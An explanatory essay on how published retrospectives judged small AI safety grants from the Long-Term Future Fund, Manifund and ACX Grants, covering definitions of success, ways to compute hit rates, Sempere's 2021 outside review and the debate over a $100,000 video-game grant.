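# What Published Retrospectives Found About Small AI Safety Grants

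## Small AI safety grants and what counts as success

AI safety is the field of research, policy work and training that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Its large philanthropic funders, such as Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), mostly support established organisations. A few much smaller funders give grants to individuals and new projects, usually between a few thousand and a few hundred thousand dollars. Some of these funders, and some outsiders, have published reviews of what became of old grants. "Success" has several meanings in these reviews, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which meaning applies.

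### The funders and what they pay for

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) collected donations, and a small group of fund managers decided how to spend them. The managers mostly did their own AI safety work and made grants on the side. The fund was part of EA Funds, a grantmaking body within effective altruism, a movement that looks for ways to do the most good with limited money and time. Its remit was the long-term future in general, but in its last years it dealt mostly with AI risk, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. EA Funds counted more than 820 grants, worth just under $35 million, by the time the fund closed in 2026. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, who ran the fund or advised on its grants, reported 141 grants for the eleven months to March 2024, averaging about $38,000. These ranged from $500 for a student's laptop to $200,000 for a year of theoretical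 research by John Wentworth.

Manifund, a charity that grew out of the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, gives chosen experts, called regrantors, budgets to grant to others on their own judgement. Each of these grants is called a regrant. Manifund's staff check that it is legal, legitimate and within the charity's mission, but no committee votes on it. At the launch in 2023, Manifund had 14 regrantors with budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. For 2025, it offered each regrantor at least $100,000 and described the typical regrant as $5,000 to $50,000. By mid-2026, the dashboard at Manifund's *Where regrantors give* showed 331 grants totalling $5.1 million, an average of roughly $15,000. Some were tiny, such as $500 for emergency travel to a conference.

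Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, runs ACX Grants and puts his own money into each round. In Astral Codex Ten's *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025), he hoped for a pool of about $1 million and expected most grants to be between $5,000 and $50,000. AI safety is only one of the programme's causes. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) lists 42 winners from 654 applicants, including a campaign against a cattle parasite and a $150,000 project to put air purifiers in schools. The AI grants include $65,000 for Good Ancestors Australia, which lobbies on AI risk, and $15,000 for research on whether language models can learn to report honestly how they reach decisions. Any success rate for ACX Grants as a whole therefore mostly reflects projects outside AI.

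Small grants usually pay for somebody's time. The LTFF paid Logan Smith $40,000 for six months of work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for finding readable concepts inside a language model. Upskilling grants are stipends that let a person study or train for the field; one from 2019 gave $10,000 to someone who wanted to learn current AI methods before starting a doctorate. Other grants pay for events, such as a two-day workshop for Europeans considering careers in AI governance ($17,900), or provide a new organisation's first funding. In July 2023 the LTFF gave Palisade Research $98,000, enough for six months of its founder's stipend and running costs. Palisade planned to build two or three demonstrations of dangerous AI capabilities for policymakers. EA Funds argues that whether a pilot project runs at all often depends on a first $25,000, and that many institutional funders do not make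 grants that small.

The activities these grants fund differ greatly in the evidence they leave. A workshop has a date and an attendance list, and anyone can check whether a new organisation still exists two years later. Six months of private study may leave nothing an outsider could find, even if the student learned a great deal.

### Payout reports and retrospectives

Funders publish two easily confused kinds of document about their grants. In a payout report, the funder describes the grants it has just made and why it made them, before any results exist. A retrospective is a review of what a set of grants led to, written after the money was spent.

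The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) is a typical payout report, covering 21 grantees and $875,150. One entry describes a $30,000 grant to Alex Turner, then a doctoral student working on ways to limit an AI system's side effects on its surroundings. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who wrote the entry, admired how Turner had gone about the work but thought the research direction very unlikely to bring much concrete progress. He recommended the grant partly because other researchers were more enthusiastic. The entry is unusually frank, but it provides no evidence about results because there were none yet. A later reviewer can use it to see what the funder hoped for and feared at the time.

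Two years later, Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched the web for what grantees from the same round and the one before it had done since. This was both a retrospective and an outside review, since Sempere had neither made nor received the grants. ACX Grants' award announcements describe what applicants intend to do. Its retrospective, Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, collects what grantees later wrote about their projects, with Alexander's comments.

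A single document can also mix the two. Zhang and colleagues wrote mainly about new grants, but added notes on outcomes to several of them. Gabriel Mukobi, who received $40,680 towards a master's degree, had published several papers, applied to six doctoral programmes and been accepted by four, and finished early enough not to need all the money. This information came from Mukobi's own progress report, so it counts as self-evaluation, meaning a judgement by the grantee or the funder. The fund chose which grants to write up at length because it found them interesting, so their outcomes are no guide to how the other hundred or so grants turned out.

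### Four meanings of success

A grant can succeed by one definition and fail by another, as an invented example shows. A funder pays a physics graduate $40,000 for six months to test a new way of detecting deception in language models. A larger funder has already approved the same request and would have paid a week later. The application promises a paper and a software tool, and in the payout report the grantmaker puts the chance of anything useful at one in five. After four months the method clearly does not work, so the graduate drops the paper and releases the tool half-finished. Two other research groups start using the tool anyway. Two years later the graduate leads a team at a government AI institute.

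The project did not deliver what it promised, since there is no paper and the tool is incomplete. Delivery is the easiest standard to check, because the reviewer needs only the application and the output, but it can be a matter of degree. The LTFF gave Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid $40,000 to turn research on steering language models into conference publications. When Zhang and colleagues wrote, two preprints were online, but neither had appeared at a conference or in a journal. Judging by delivery also penalizes projects that change course for good reasons. Neuronpedia began as a game and received $2,500 from Manifund's regrantors in 2023. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026*, it later became open-source software that DeepMind and Anthropic use to study the insides of their models. That is hardly a failure, though it is not what the applicant set out to build.

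The invented grant did well against expectations, since the grantmaker thought it would probably yield nothing and two groups now use the tool. Sempere graded real grants this way, on a scale from "more successful than expected" down to "not successful". But the grade depends on the forecast as much as on the work. If the grantmaker had put the chance of success at four in five instead of one in five, the same half-finished tool would be a disappointment. Funders seldom publish a numerical forecast, and Sempere found the reasoning behind some LTFF grants opaque, so reviewers have to infer what the funder expected.

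A reviewer can instead ask whether the person or organisation went on to do important work, as the physics graduate did. Manifund uses this standard when it presents its best regrants. In October 2023 the regrantor Joel Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of Rob Long's time, so that Long could research AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and assessed the possible welfare of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. This standard counts benefits that arrive long after the grant period, which a reviewer looking only at delivery would miss. But it also counts everything a talented person later achieves, however little the grant contributed.

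The remaining meaning of success is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant. Impact Frontiers' *Module Overview* gives essentially this definition and attributes it to economists and professional evaluators. The invented grant nearly fails by this measure, because without it the graduate would have started only a week later with the larger funder's money. The small funder contributed that week, plus whatever the larger funder did with the $40,000 it saved. Manifund has this in mind when it tells regrantors that its donors do not want their money to replace Open Philanthropy's, and encourages them to look in their own networks for people whom larger funders have not noticed.

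A grant's counterfactual impact depends on what the applicant would have done without it, as well as on whether another funder would have paid. An applicant who gets no grant may do the work unpaid, or do it more slowly around a part-time job, so the effect of a grant can be that the work happens sooner. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson credits the first grant to Timaeus, an AI safety research group, with speeding up its research by months, which is a smaller claim than saying Timaeus would never have existed without it.

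Now suppose the invented case had no larger funder, and without the $40,000 the graduate would have gone back to physics for good. The grant's counterfactual impact would then be large. But the tool, the missing paper and the job at the institute would be the same, so a reviewer who looked only at public output would write the same review in both cases. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to ask the graduate or the other funder, and then decide how far to trust the answer.

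### Three ways to compute a hit rate

Once a reviewer has defined success, they can then calculate a hit rate, the share of grants that succeeded. It can be measured by number (successful grants as a share of all grants), by dollars (the share of the money granted that went to successful grants), or by value (the share of the whole portfolio's good that came from successful grants).

The following portfolio of ten grants is invented, and so are its units of value.

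| Grants | Total cost | Value produced | Counted as successes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 software project | $10,000 | 90 | Yes |
| 1 workshop | $20,000 | 3 | Yes |
| 1 upskilling grant | $20,000 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 research stipends | $250,000 | 5 | No |
| 2 new organisations | $200,000 | 0 | No |
| All 10 grants | $500,000 | 100 | 3 of 10 |

Three of the ten grants succeeded, a hit rate of 30 per cent. The three successes were cheap, so they account for 10 per cent of the dollars spent but 95 per cent of the value. A funder could correctly report any of these figures as its "success rate".

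These measures also respond differently to luck. If the software project had produced nothing, the success rate by number would have fallen from 30 to 20 per cent and the rate by dollars from 10 to 8 per cent, while the value of the whole portfolio would have fallen by nine-tenths. A portfolio can also have a high success rate by value without having done much good, because that rate measures only how much of the good came from grants the reviewer counted as successes.

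Real portfolios have complications that are not in the table. AI safety has no agreed unit of value, so a success rate measured by value depends on someone's estimate or on a proxy such as the money an organisation later raised. Manifund's 331 grants went to 201 projects, because regrantors often fund the same project. Five regrantors gave a total of $365,000 to Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, and if it does well, a reviewer could count one success or five. Outside reviewers also cannot include unpublished grants in either the successes or the total. In the eleven months that Zhang and colleagues covered, 13 grantees who received a total of $529,819 asked the LTFF to publish nothing about their grants.

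### Hits-based giving

Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants will achieve little, because a few very large successes are expected to make up for the rest. The reasoning is based on expected value, the size of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. Ten safe grants that each produce 5 units of value are worth 50 together. Ten risky grants, each with a one-in-ten chance of producing 90 units and otherwise nothing, have a combined expected value of 90, although on average nine of them fail. A funder who cares only about the total should therefore prefer the risky grants.

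EA Funds expects most grants from the LTFF's successor fund to return little or nothing. The same idea shaped how the LTFF voted. Zhang and colleagues describe a general policy of leaning towards a grant when one manager was very excited and the others neutral, on the theory that backing one manager's enthusiasm produces more big successes than requiring consensus. The LTFF approved a $99,330 grant to Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people new to the field, although two of the managers who had examined it closely doubted that it met the fund's bar. Manifund's regrantors can make grants without a colleague's agreement, and Manifund considers the more speculative grants that result an advantage.

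Funders often compare this kind of giving to venture capital, where outcomes are measured in dollars, so investors can check how returns are distributed. Chris Dixon of the investment firm a16z, quoted on the website Trend Following, found that about 6 per cent of investments, representing 4.5 per cent of the money invested, had produced about 60 per cent of all returns. The charts in a16z's *Performance Data and the Babe Ruth Effect in Venture Capital* show that great funds lost money on a larger share of their investments than good funds did, so ranking the two groups by number of successes would have put the good funds first.

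## The 2021 outside review of the Long-Term Future Fund's 2018 and 2019 grants

Sempere published his review of LTFF grantees in June 2021, at the suggestion of Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools. The review was meant partly to test how much a reviewer could learn from public information alone. Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had tried something similar.

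### Which grants he graded

The review covers the rounds of November 2018 and April 2019. Under its earlier leader, Nick Beckstead, the fund had given mostly to established organisations and gave little explanation for its grants. The team that followed made more grants, took bigger risks and published its reasons, so Sempere could compare the results with those reasons. By mid-2021, every grantee had had at least two years to produce results.

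Neither round was typical of later ones. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2018* (2018) explains that the managers ran a very short application process to finish before the end-of-year giving season. About a fifth of the available money stayed in the fund because they had no time to evaluate other applications that looked promising. The fund reported that in the April 2019 round, an unexpected donation of about $715,000 arrived after applications had opened, and the managers took applications for another two weeks.

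The team changed too. *Long-Term Future Fund November Grant Decisions* (Zhu, Toner and colleagues, 2018) lists the five people who made the 2018 grants. Adam Gleave and Asya Bergal, who wrote up grants in *November 2020* (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020), are not among them. By then the fund was getting three times as many applications as in its previous round. Readers objected that the 2018 fund differed from the 2021 fund, and Sempere added a warning that his results might not carry over.

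Several of the grants had little to do with AI. One paid for a biosecurity meeting, and another for a postdoc on the psychology of effective altruism. Since Sempere did not publish each grant's grade, readers cannot work out a success rate for the AI grants alone.

The managers recommended 28 grants over the two rounds, five in November and 23 in April. Sempere graded 23 and left out five, worth $195,000, because of a perceived conflict of interest. He also avoided grading people who had told him about their work before any evaluation was expected. Private donors ended up paying for two of the April grants, so he had to decide whether to count them. His dollar amounts add up to what the fund paid plus one of those two.

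The reviewer was an outsider to these grants but not financially independent of the fund, which had awarded him $41,337 in November 2020 for a year of research, some of it with Gooen. Gooen had received $90,000 in the two rounds under review. Neither award shows that the grades are biased, and leaving out five grants was a sensible precaution.

Aiming for "80% of value in 20% of the time", Sempere briefly searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong (a discussion site where some AI safety researchers post their work) and the EA Forum, its counterpart for effective altruism. He had the fund's published reasons for each grant but not the applications, and he contacted few people.

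### The grades and the success rates they allow

| Grade | Grants | Dollars | Average grant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 | $29,750 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 | $29,450 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 | $26,667 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 | $36,667 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 | $47,983 |
| All graded grants | 23 | $803,650 | $34,941 |

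Eleven grants succeeded, in the sense that they did at least as well as expected. The success rate depends on how one treats the grants with missing outcomes.

| Treatment of missing outcomes | Success rate by number | By dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count the 6 unknowns as failures | 11 of 23 (48%) | 41% |
| Leave the 6 unknowns out | 11 of 17 (65%) | 63% |
| Count the 6 unknowns as successes | 17 of 23 (74%) | 76% |
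| Count the 6 unknowns and the 5 excluded grants as failures | 11 of 28 (39%) | 33% |

The 17 grants are a small sample, and not a random one, since it includes only grants that left traces on the web. Even if they were a random draw from all the grants the fund might have made in those years, the 95 per cent interval around the 65 per cent figure would run from roughly 41 to 83 per cent.

Sempere gives "a 30 to 40% success rate" without showing how he calculated it. The rates in the first three rows of the table are all higher, but the last row fits, at 39 per cent by number of grants and 33 per cent by dollars, so he may have divided by all 28 grants. If so, 11 grants that he could not or would not grade count as failures in his figure.

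The dollar figures are even less reliable, because one grant makes up so much of the total. The fund's largest grant was $150,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. That is more than the total for any of the middle three grades in the table. It can't be in the top grade either, because $39,000 of that grade's $178,500 went to a maker of videos, leaving only $139,500. So the CFAR grant was either one of the unknowns or one of the five exclusions. If it was an unknown, counting it as a success and the other unknowns as failures would raise the success rate by dollars from 41 to 59 per cent.

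### The six unknown outcomes

Sempere first thought that grantees with no visible work online had probably failed. He changed his mind after following up on some of the grants. Some of these grantees, though he does not say how many, had produced work that was unpublished, hard for an outsider to interpret, or hard to find.

A lack of visible results is still some evidence that a grant failed if people publicise good results more readily than bad ones. The strength of that evidence depends on how often successes leave no trace. If successes leave no trace as often as failures do, about four of the six unknown grants went well, and the overall success rate is the same 65 per cent as among the visible ones. If only one success in ten leaves no trace, the 11 visible successes imply about 12 in all, so perhaps one of the unknown grants went well and the overall rate is a little over half. The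 review contains no evidence about which assumption is closer to the truth.

These grantees may have been hard to find whatever they achieved. In a 2019 EA Forum thread, *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, a reader remarked that most of the independent AI safety researchers the fund had supported that year had little or no online presence. A manager replied that few people who were active online had applied, and that some grantees had come through a colleague's networking. People who didn't post before their grant may well not post after it. For three of the April grants, $30,000 each to independent researchers, the fund expected researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, to assess the quality of the work, and even a very favourable assessment might never have been published online.

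Another participant in that thread was more critical of private research, arguing that a field makes progress when people write up their ideas so that others can build on them, and that six months of unpublished thinking is at best a partial success. That seems right for a grant meant to produce research, but less so for one meant to help somebody learn.

### What "than expected" meant

The grades compare results with expectations, but the fund had not recorded its expectations in a checkable form. In the April 2019 write-ups, the managers gave hopes, doubts and reasons but set no measurable targets. Their entry for one $40,000 grant has only two sentences, one on the grant's purpose and one on the applicant's past work and good references. Sempere therefore reconstructed the expectations himself. When a reader asked whose expectations the grades referred to, he conceded that this was tricky.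 He had judged each grant by whether it achieved the purpose in the fund's rationale, or something similarly valuable if the plan had changed.

Some reasons for making a grant are hard to grade. In November 2018 the fund gave $10,000 to Ought, a non-profit working on practical uses of AI alignment ideas, partly to show other applicants what sort of organisation it was likely to support. Announcing the grant was enough to achieve that aim.

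Sempere published two of his evaluations in full. One covers a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment. At the time of the grant, his videos averaged about 20,000 views. The nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000, or about 963,000 in total. Assuming one grant a year, Sempere put the cost at 7 cents a view, which he thought very cheap. (Two payments of $39,000 would make it 8 cents.) Miles also earned around $12,000 a year from Patreon supporters, so the fund was not solely responsible for the views, but Sempere would have considered even 30 cents a view cheap. He graded the grant "more successful than expected".

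The view counts are solid, but the grade does not follow from them. Sempere himself says that the videos' value probably depends on whether they lead to new researchers, new donors or some wider change in society, which is still uncertain. Habryka liked that Miles was trying to interest future researchers rather than simply reach the largest possible audience. Miles had also told the fund that making the videos would push him to study the papers and become a technical researcher himself. Sempere's evidence of success is audience size, which neither Habryka nor Miles had given as the main goal. A before-and-after comparison also cannot show how much the channel would have grown without the $39,000.

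The other published evaluation is of Kocherga, a community hub in Moscow for people interested in effective altruism and in improving their own reasoning. Its organiser, Vyacheslav Matyuhin, received $50,000. This time Sempere contacted the grantee, partly because Kocherga's website was in Russian. Matyuhin told him that the grant had kept the hub going until 2020, after which it covered its own costs. It moved online during the pandemic and, at the time of the review, was running 8 to 12 events a week with 100 to 120 registrations. Sempere concluded that the case for Kocherga looked much the same as it had three years earlier and graded it "as successful as expected".

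A stricter reviewer could have rated the grant to Matyuhin's team lower. The team had applied for money to add two people, start a new community-building strategy and become a model for other cities. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, the hub's events already drew roughly 100 people a week before the grant. Two years later attendance was about the same, though keeping it steady through a pandemic was an achievement. Habryka had also hoped that the grant would strengthen links between Russian talent and the English-speaking research community, but Sempere's published evaluation does not cover whether it did. A more generous reviewer could have started from Matyuhin's statement that the grant kept the hub open. Another fund had already turned the project down, so the grant may have had real counterfactual impact, although the main evidence for this comes from the grantee.

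### Whether the results were good news

Sempere found his figure of 30 to 40 per cent intuitively disappointing, but said it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter initially had the opposite reaction, and wondered whether such positive results meant the fund was taking too little risk.

Another commenter made what I think is the most useful point in the discussion. Excluding the unknowns, six grants beat expectations, five met them and six fell short, which is close to what a funder with accurate expectations should see, however good or bad its grants are. The symmetry is mild evidence that the managers' hopes, or at least Sempere's reconstruction of them, were realistic, but it is not evidence that the grants were worth making.

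The scale's top grade also covers both pleasant surprises and enormous successes, so it cannot show whether any grant was an enormous success. A commenter pointed out that the table is compatible with one grant having produced 99 per cent of all the good, and that this could even be a grant rated "not as successful as hoped for". Sempere agreed in the discussion that he should have used more categories.

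The suggested candidate for a higher category was Roam Research, a company that makes note-taking software. Its LTFF money came later in 2019, outside the two rounds in the review. Habryka reported that Roam later raised its first round of investment, and that its founder partly credited the security the grant had provided. Even this grant's success is hard to judge, because Roam's investors were betting on a profitable company, while the fund had supported it because researchers found the software useful.

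### Which kinds of grantee did better

Grantees who had already done the sort of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. Sempere suggests a pattern in which people first do something unpaid, show they can do it, and later get money for it. He notes that this has trade-offs. An obvious one is that it favours people who can afford to work for nothing.

Sempere published no figures behind this finding, and his method would tend to produce it even if it were untrue. People with a track record usually have a website, an audience or a list of papers, so a brief search is more likely to turn up their later work. A newcomer who did equally well might have been counted among the unknowns. Sempere also knew about grantees' earlier work when he graded their later work.

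In the comments he added some finer distinctions:

- Conferences and workshops generally took place as planned.
- Individuals did better than organisations, though there were few organisations to judge.
- Most individual researchers did visibly well, and those who didn't seemed to have had vaguer plans. Sempere admitted that he might be calling their plans vague because the research had failed.
- There was only one upskilling grant, so the review is no guide to how such grants turn out.

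A commenter who had read the private version reported few surprises and thought that regular readers of the two forums could guess most of the grades from the list of grantees. This could mean that both the grades and the grantees' reputations in this small community are accurate, or that the grades were partly based on those reputations.

### Why the individual verdicts stayed private

The full document gives the evidence and a grade for each grantee. Sempere showed it to some of the fund's managers and decided against publishing it. He expected some people to find a public grade unfair, stressful or intrusive. Researchers who had produced nothing might already feel bad about it, and a negative review could lead others to treat them poorly. He assumed most of them had taken a risky bet in good faith. His grades were also fairly speculative, and a mistaken one might do disproportionate harm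 to the grantee.

I think the last reason is the strongest. An error in one of 23 grades shifts the overall success rate by about four percentage points, but if that grade is published under somebody's name, the error could come up whenever an employer searches for them.

When Sempere asked the EA Forum for views, one respondent worried about deterring applicants, especially to a fund whose projects often fail for ordinary reasons. In the Long-Term Future Fund's November 2020 report, the managers said they had already heard that detailed write-ups might be putting people off, and they made their first anonymous grant, of up to $40,000 to a doctoral student. If write-ups of new grants can deter people, grades published two years later surely could too.

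One commenter observed that readers can learn little from a success rate when they cannot see what the reviewer counted as a failure. Because the individual grades were private, readers also could not correct mistakes in them. Suggested compromises included letting each grantee veto publication of their evaluation, and at least one 2019 grantee volunteered to have theirs made public. But if only willing grantees' evaluations were published, successes would be overrepresented. Removing names would do little to hide grantees' identities, because the fund had already published each recipient's name, grant amount and project.

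Another respondent proposed treating individuals and groups differently. If a quick search finds nothing about one person, a reviewer can fairly say in public only that the outcome is unclear. If it finds nothing about seven grantees out of ten, the reviewer can reasonably say that the round looks disappointing without accusing anyone. Sempere's table comes close to this approach, but readers have to take 21 of its 23 grades on trust.

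### What happened to some of the grants later

A few of the better-known projects later received more funding. In 2019 Habryka worried that Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, had nobody working on it full-time. The fund gave it $70,000 of the $150,000 it asked for. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) records another $65,000 for Metaculus a year later. AI Safety Camp, which brings aspiring researchers together to work on small projects, got $25,000 in April 2019, when Habryka was unsure whether he had seen significant good results from earlier camps. By November he had heard from more past participants, whose feedback was mostly positive, and he announced a further $29,000. The fund was still supporting Miles's videos in 2023, when it paid him $121,575 for another year.

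Renewals like these show that the funder was satisfied or at least still hopeful. They are a form of self-evaluation, since the same fund, and in some cases the same manager, made both decisions.

Funding from other sources is somewhat better evidence, and Gooen's work attracted a good deal of it. The fund had paid him $20,000 in November 2018 and $70,000 the following April, mainly to develop forecasting software, including an application called Foretold. His Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which dates from 2019, had received over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute*. Both funders had similar interests to the LTFF's, so their judgements may not have been wholly independent of it.

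The institute still exists. Gooen was leading it in 2026, according to the Foresight Institute's *Ozzie Gooen*, which names his main project as LongtermWiki, a structured knowledge base about organisations and debates in AI safety. A reviewer judging the 2019 grant by Gooen's later work would call it a success, but one judging it by Foretold, the software in the application, would need to find out what became of that software.

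## What the Long-Term Future Fund published about its own results, 2021 to 2026

In the five years after Sempere's review, the LTFF's managers said fairly little in public about how their grants had turned out. Most of what they did say is in a departing chair's farewell post and in replies to readers on the EA Forum. The most formal assessment of the fund came from a charity deciding whether to recommend it to donors, and the charity mainly judged how the managers made decisions.

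### More grants and fewer write-ups

When Asya Bergal joined the fund in June 2020, five part-time managers were giving away about $1.35 million a year in three rounds. Bergal became chair in February 2021 and replaced the rounds with rolling applications. The first two rows below come from *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (Bergal, 2023), and the last comes from Zhang and colleagues.

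| Period | Applications | Grants approved | Amount | Share approved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | about $1.3 million | 16% |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | about $9.1 million | 30% |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | $6.3 million | 19% |

The share of applications approved almost doubled and then fell back, probably in part because of money. Bergal reports in *Long-Term Future Fund*, the payout report for December 2021, that the fund received $2,583,000 from Open Philanthropy and $1,417,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund at the end of 2021. The total was about three times what the fund had given away in 2020. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX also brought a great deal of money into effective altruism until it collapsed in November 2022. The applicants may have changed too, but a reviewer who sampled only 2022 grants would probably be looking at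 an unusually permissive year.

Until then, the managers had published detailed reports on their grants. Bergal stopped requiring these because the managers were overwhelmed with applications, and the fund switched to a public database of grants. She hoped individual managers would still publish write-ups. In hindsight, she thought it obvious that they wouldn't unless she actively encouraged them.

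Bergal also let grantees opt out of public reporting. From January 2022 to April 2023, 52 grantees asked for no public report, according to the payout report *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). They received $1.41 million, or 11 per cent, of the $13.0 million the managers recommended. The fund paid out 327 grants in those sixteen months, so about 16 per cent of grants went unreported. In the next eleven months, 13 grantees opted out completely and another 25, who received $790,251, asked the fund to leave out their names, according to Zhang and colleagues. An outsider could have traced roughly four-fifths of the money recommended in those eleven months to a named recipient.

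If a reviewer found that half of the visible grants from the earlier period had succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from 42 to 58 per cent, because 16 per cent of the grants are hidden. In a 2024 forum discussion, a member of the fund's team regretted that its notable advocacy grants were private, though they accounted for very little of the money. This is slight evidence that the hidden grants include some of the better ones.

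Bergal defended both changes. She had always thought the LTFF had a stronger case for spending its hours on making more good grants than on contributing to public knowledge by explaining its decisions, though she accepted that others might reasonably disagree. Her position is easy to understand, since most managers worked between three and ten hours a week on the fund. If checking up on an old grant took one hour, a manager working five hours a week would need the whole of the next year to check the 263 grants made in a single year.

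The two aims are harder to separate than this suggests, because managers who find out which of their grants worked can choose better ones next time. The old write-ups also recorded the managers' hopes for their grants, which Sempere needed for his grades. A later reviewer who has only a database entry stating a grant's purpose can check whether the grantee delivered, but has little idea how likely the managers thought success was.

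### The seven grants Bergal singled out

Looking back in 2023, Bergal considered several of the fund's grants "great" and named seven public grantees who stood out to her. Two were individual researchers, David Krueger and Vanessa Kosoy. Robert Miles explains AI safety in videos, and the podcast AXRP does so through interviews with researchers. The others were the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and skilled forecasters debated the chances of human extinction, and SERI MATS, a training programme that pairs promising alignment researchers with mentors.

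Some of these grants were large for the fund. The forum version of the April 2023 payout report lists $316,000 for SERI MATS in June 2022 and $200,000 for Manifold's three founders to build their platform over four months. The average grant paid in that period was about $37,000.

The list is a self-evaluation, and Bergal did not explain the individual choices. She was mostly writing about what the fund could have done better. After an early reader told her the draft sounded too negative about the fund overall, she gave her best guess that it had been "pretty (positively) impactful". She kept that part short because she thought payout reports and the grants database already documented most of the impact, but those sources mostly describe grants at the time the fund made them.

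A funder that practises hits-based giving has good reason to point to its biggest successes. But readers can't judge whether these made up for the failures without knowing how large each success was and how much it depended on the fund's money. For SERI MATS, they would need to know who else was paying and whether the programme would have run without the $316,000. Bergal did not report the size of the successes or how much they depended on the fund, and she did not estimate how many of the other grants had failed. Almost any funder with several hundred grants could name seven good ones. Miles is the only person on her list whose grant Sempere evaluated in print, and that evaluation was based on view counts.

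Bergal saw no particular reason to think that the quality of grantmaking had declined as the fund grew, but she described its new way of working as a "solitary grantmaking machine". By default, one manager now looked at each application and Bergal gave it a second look, whereas previously there had been lively discussion.

A former manager made a more pointed criticism in the comments, saying that busy managers relied on their own networks and on other people's impressions of applicants, so people they already knew were much more likely to get money. Managers also found it hard to evaluate ambitious new organisations in the time available, and relied more on Open Philanthropy's opinion when they tried. If this is right, the fund turned down some promising applicants its managers didn't know, and a review of funded grants would not include them.

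### The evaluations the fund announced

Later in 2023, a reader on the EA Forum asked what share of people with upskilling grants were doing useful work several years on. Someone answering for the fund replied that it had nothing public yet but was conducting retrospective evaluations and expected to publish them eventually. Most would involve outside groups, to reduce bias and make the results easier to share. These groups would probably still come from within effective altruism, because they would understand which results mattered. The respondent hoped to share more concrete data within a few months.

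By 2024 the fund had commissioned some retrospective work but had been "unhappy with the results", according to a comment by a member of its team on *Review of past grants*. The team member was looking for a better approach and thought this should be a priority for the following six months. The areas listed as worth reviewing were technical AI safety, AI governance, biosecurity, general research on the long-term future, public communication, and building research fields and communities.

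"Unhappy with the results" could mean that either the evaluations or the grants were poor. The first is more likely, given the remark about finding a better approach. Either way, even an outside evaluation is weak protection against bias if the funder that commissioned it can decline to publish it. An agreement to publish whatever the evaluators found would have been much stronger protection.

The two posts that announced the fund's closure in 2026 cite no retrospective evaluation, even though both praise or discuss the fund's track record.

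### The $100,000 video game

The 2024 discussion began with a post by Nicolae, an outsider who had gone through EA Funds' grants database to see what some of the projects had produced. The post focused on $100,000 that the LTFF approved in July 2022 for Lone Pine Games. The company was to develop and market a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that will let people switch it off.

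Almost two years later, Nicolae could find no mention of the game online except the fund's own entry. The company had released only one title, a city-building simulator from 2020, and had since abandoned it. Nicolae also doubted the funded game would have been worth making, since Miles had already explained the problem in videos in 2017. Nicolae thought the money could have saved 20 to 30 children's lives.

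Habryka, the grant's main evaluator, agreed that it looked bad in retrospect. He said he probably wouldn't make the same grant now, because nothing good had come of it and money was no longer so plentiful. He still thought games were a promising way to explain AI safety, and compared the result to that of most software start-ups. He pointed out that $100,000 pays a competent engineer for only two to five months at market salaries.

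Another member of the fund's team supplied facts that Nicolae could not have found online. Grantees sent progress reports every six months. The fund had not paid this grant in stages, though in hindsight doing so might have been a good idea. As far as the team member knew, the developers had put in the hours they had promised. The fund's agreements often allowed it to take money back for unsatisfactory progress, but it was reluctant to do so unless both sides had defined satisfactory progress beforehand. Writing such criteria for a speculative project could double the time needed to evaluate an application.

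Even if the developers had finished the game, the managers might still have disagreed about whether it was a success, because they disagreed about the effect of *Universal Paperclips*, an existing game in which the player is an AI that makes paperclips. It had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One manager knew of nobody who had gone into technical AI safety because of it and thought it had almost no traceable long-term effect. Habryka knew several people who said they had found safety ideas through it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. Other readers agreed with him, one from personal experience and another arguing that people rarely credit a decision to a single advertisement. Habryka suggested settling it with a survey question.

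Some critics were more interested in how the fund had decided to pay for the game than in the fact that it was missing. One argued that the grant had been a mistake from the start, and that a fund which expects most of its grants to fail can excuse anything and learn nothing. That goes too far, since a grant can be a bad bet even in a portfolio of long shots. One participant who defended speculative giving guessed that this grant had fallen below the fund's own standard for 2022. But the critic's worry is reasonable when a funder has recorded no forecasts. Another reader proposed that funders label their long shots in advance, so that they could not describe ordinary failures as long shots afterwards.

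Defenders also objected to the comparison with saving children's lives, because the LTFF had promised donors it would spend their money on the long-term future, so it could not have bought medicine. Nicolae had written that donors expected analysis as rigorous as that of GiveWell, which is known for its detailed research on global health charities. Two managers replied that they had never offered this. One noted that the average LTFF grant was around $40,000 and the average GiveWell grant more than $5 million, and guessed that the difference in effort per grant was at least as large. Habryka told donors who wanted that kind of rigour not to give to the LTFF.

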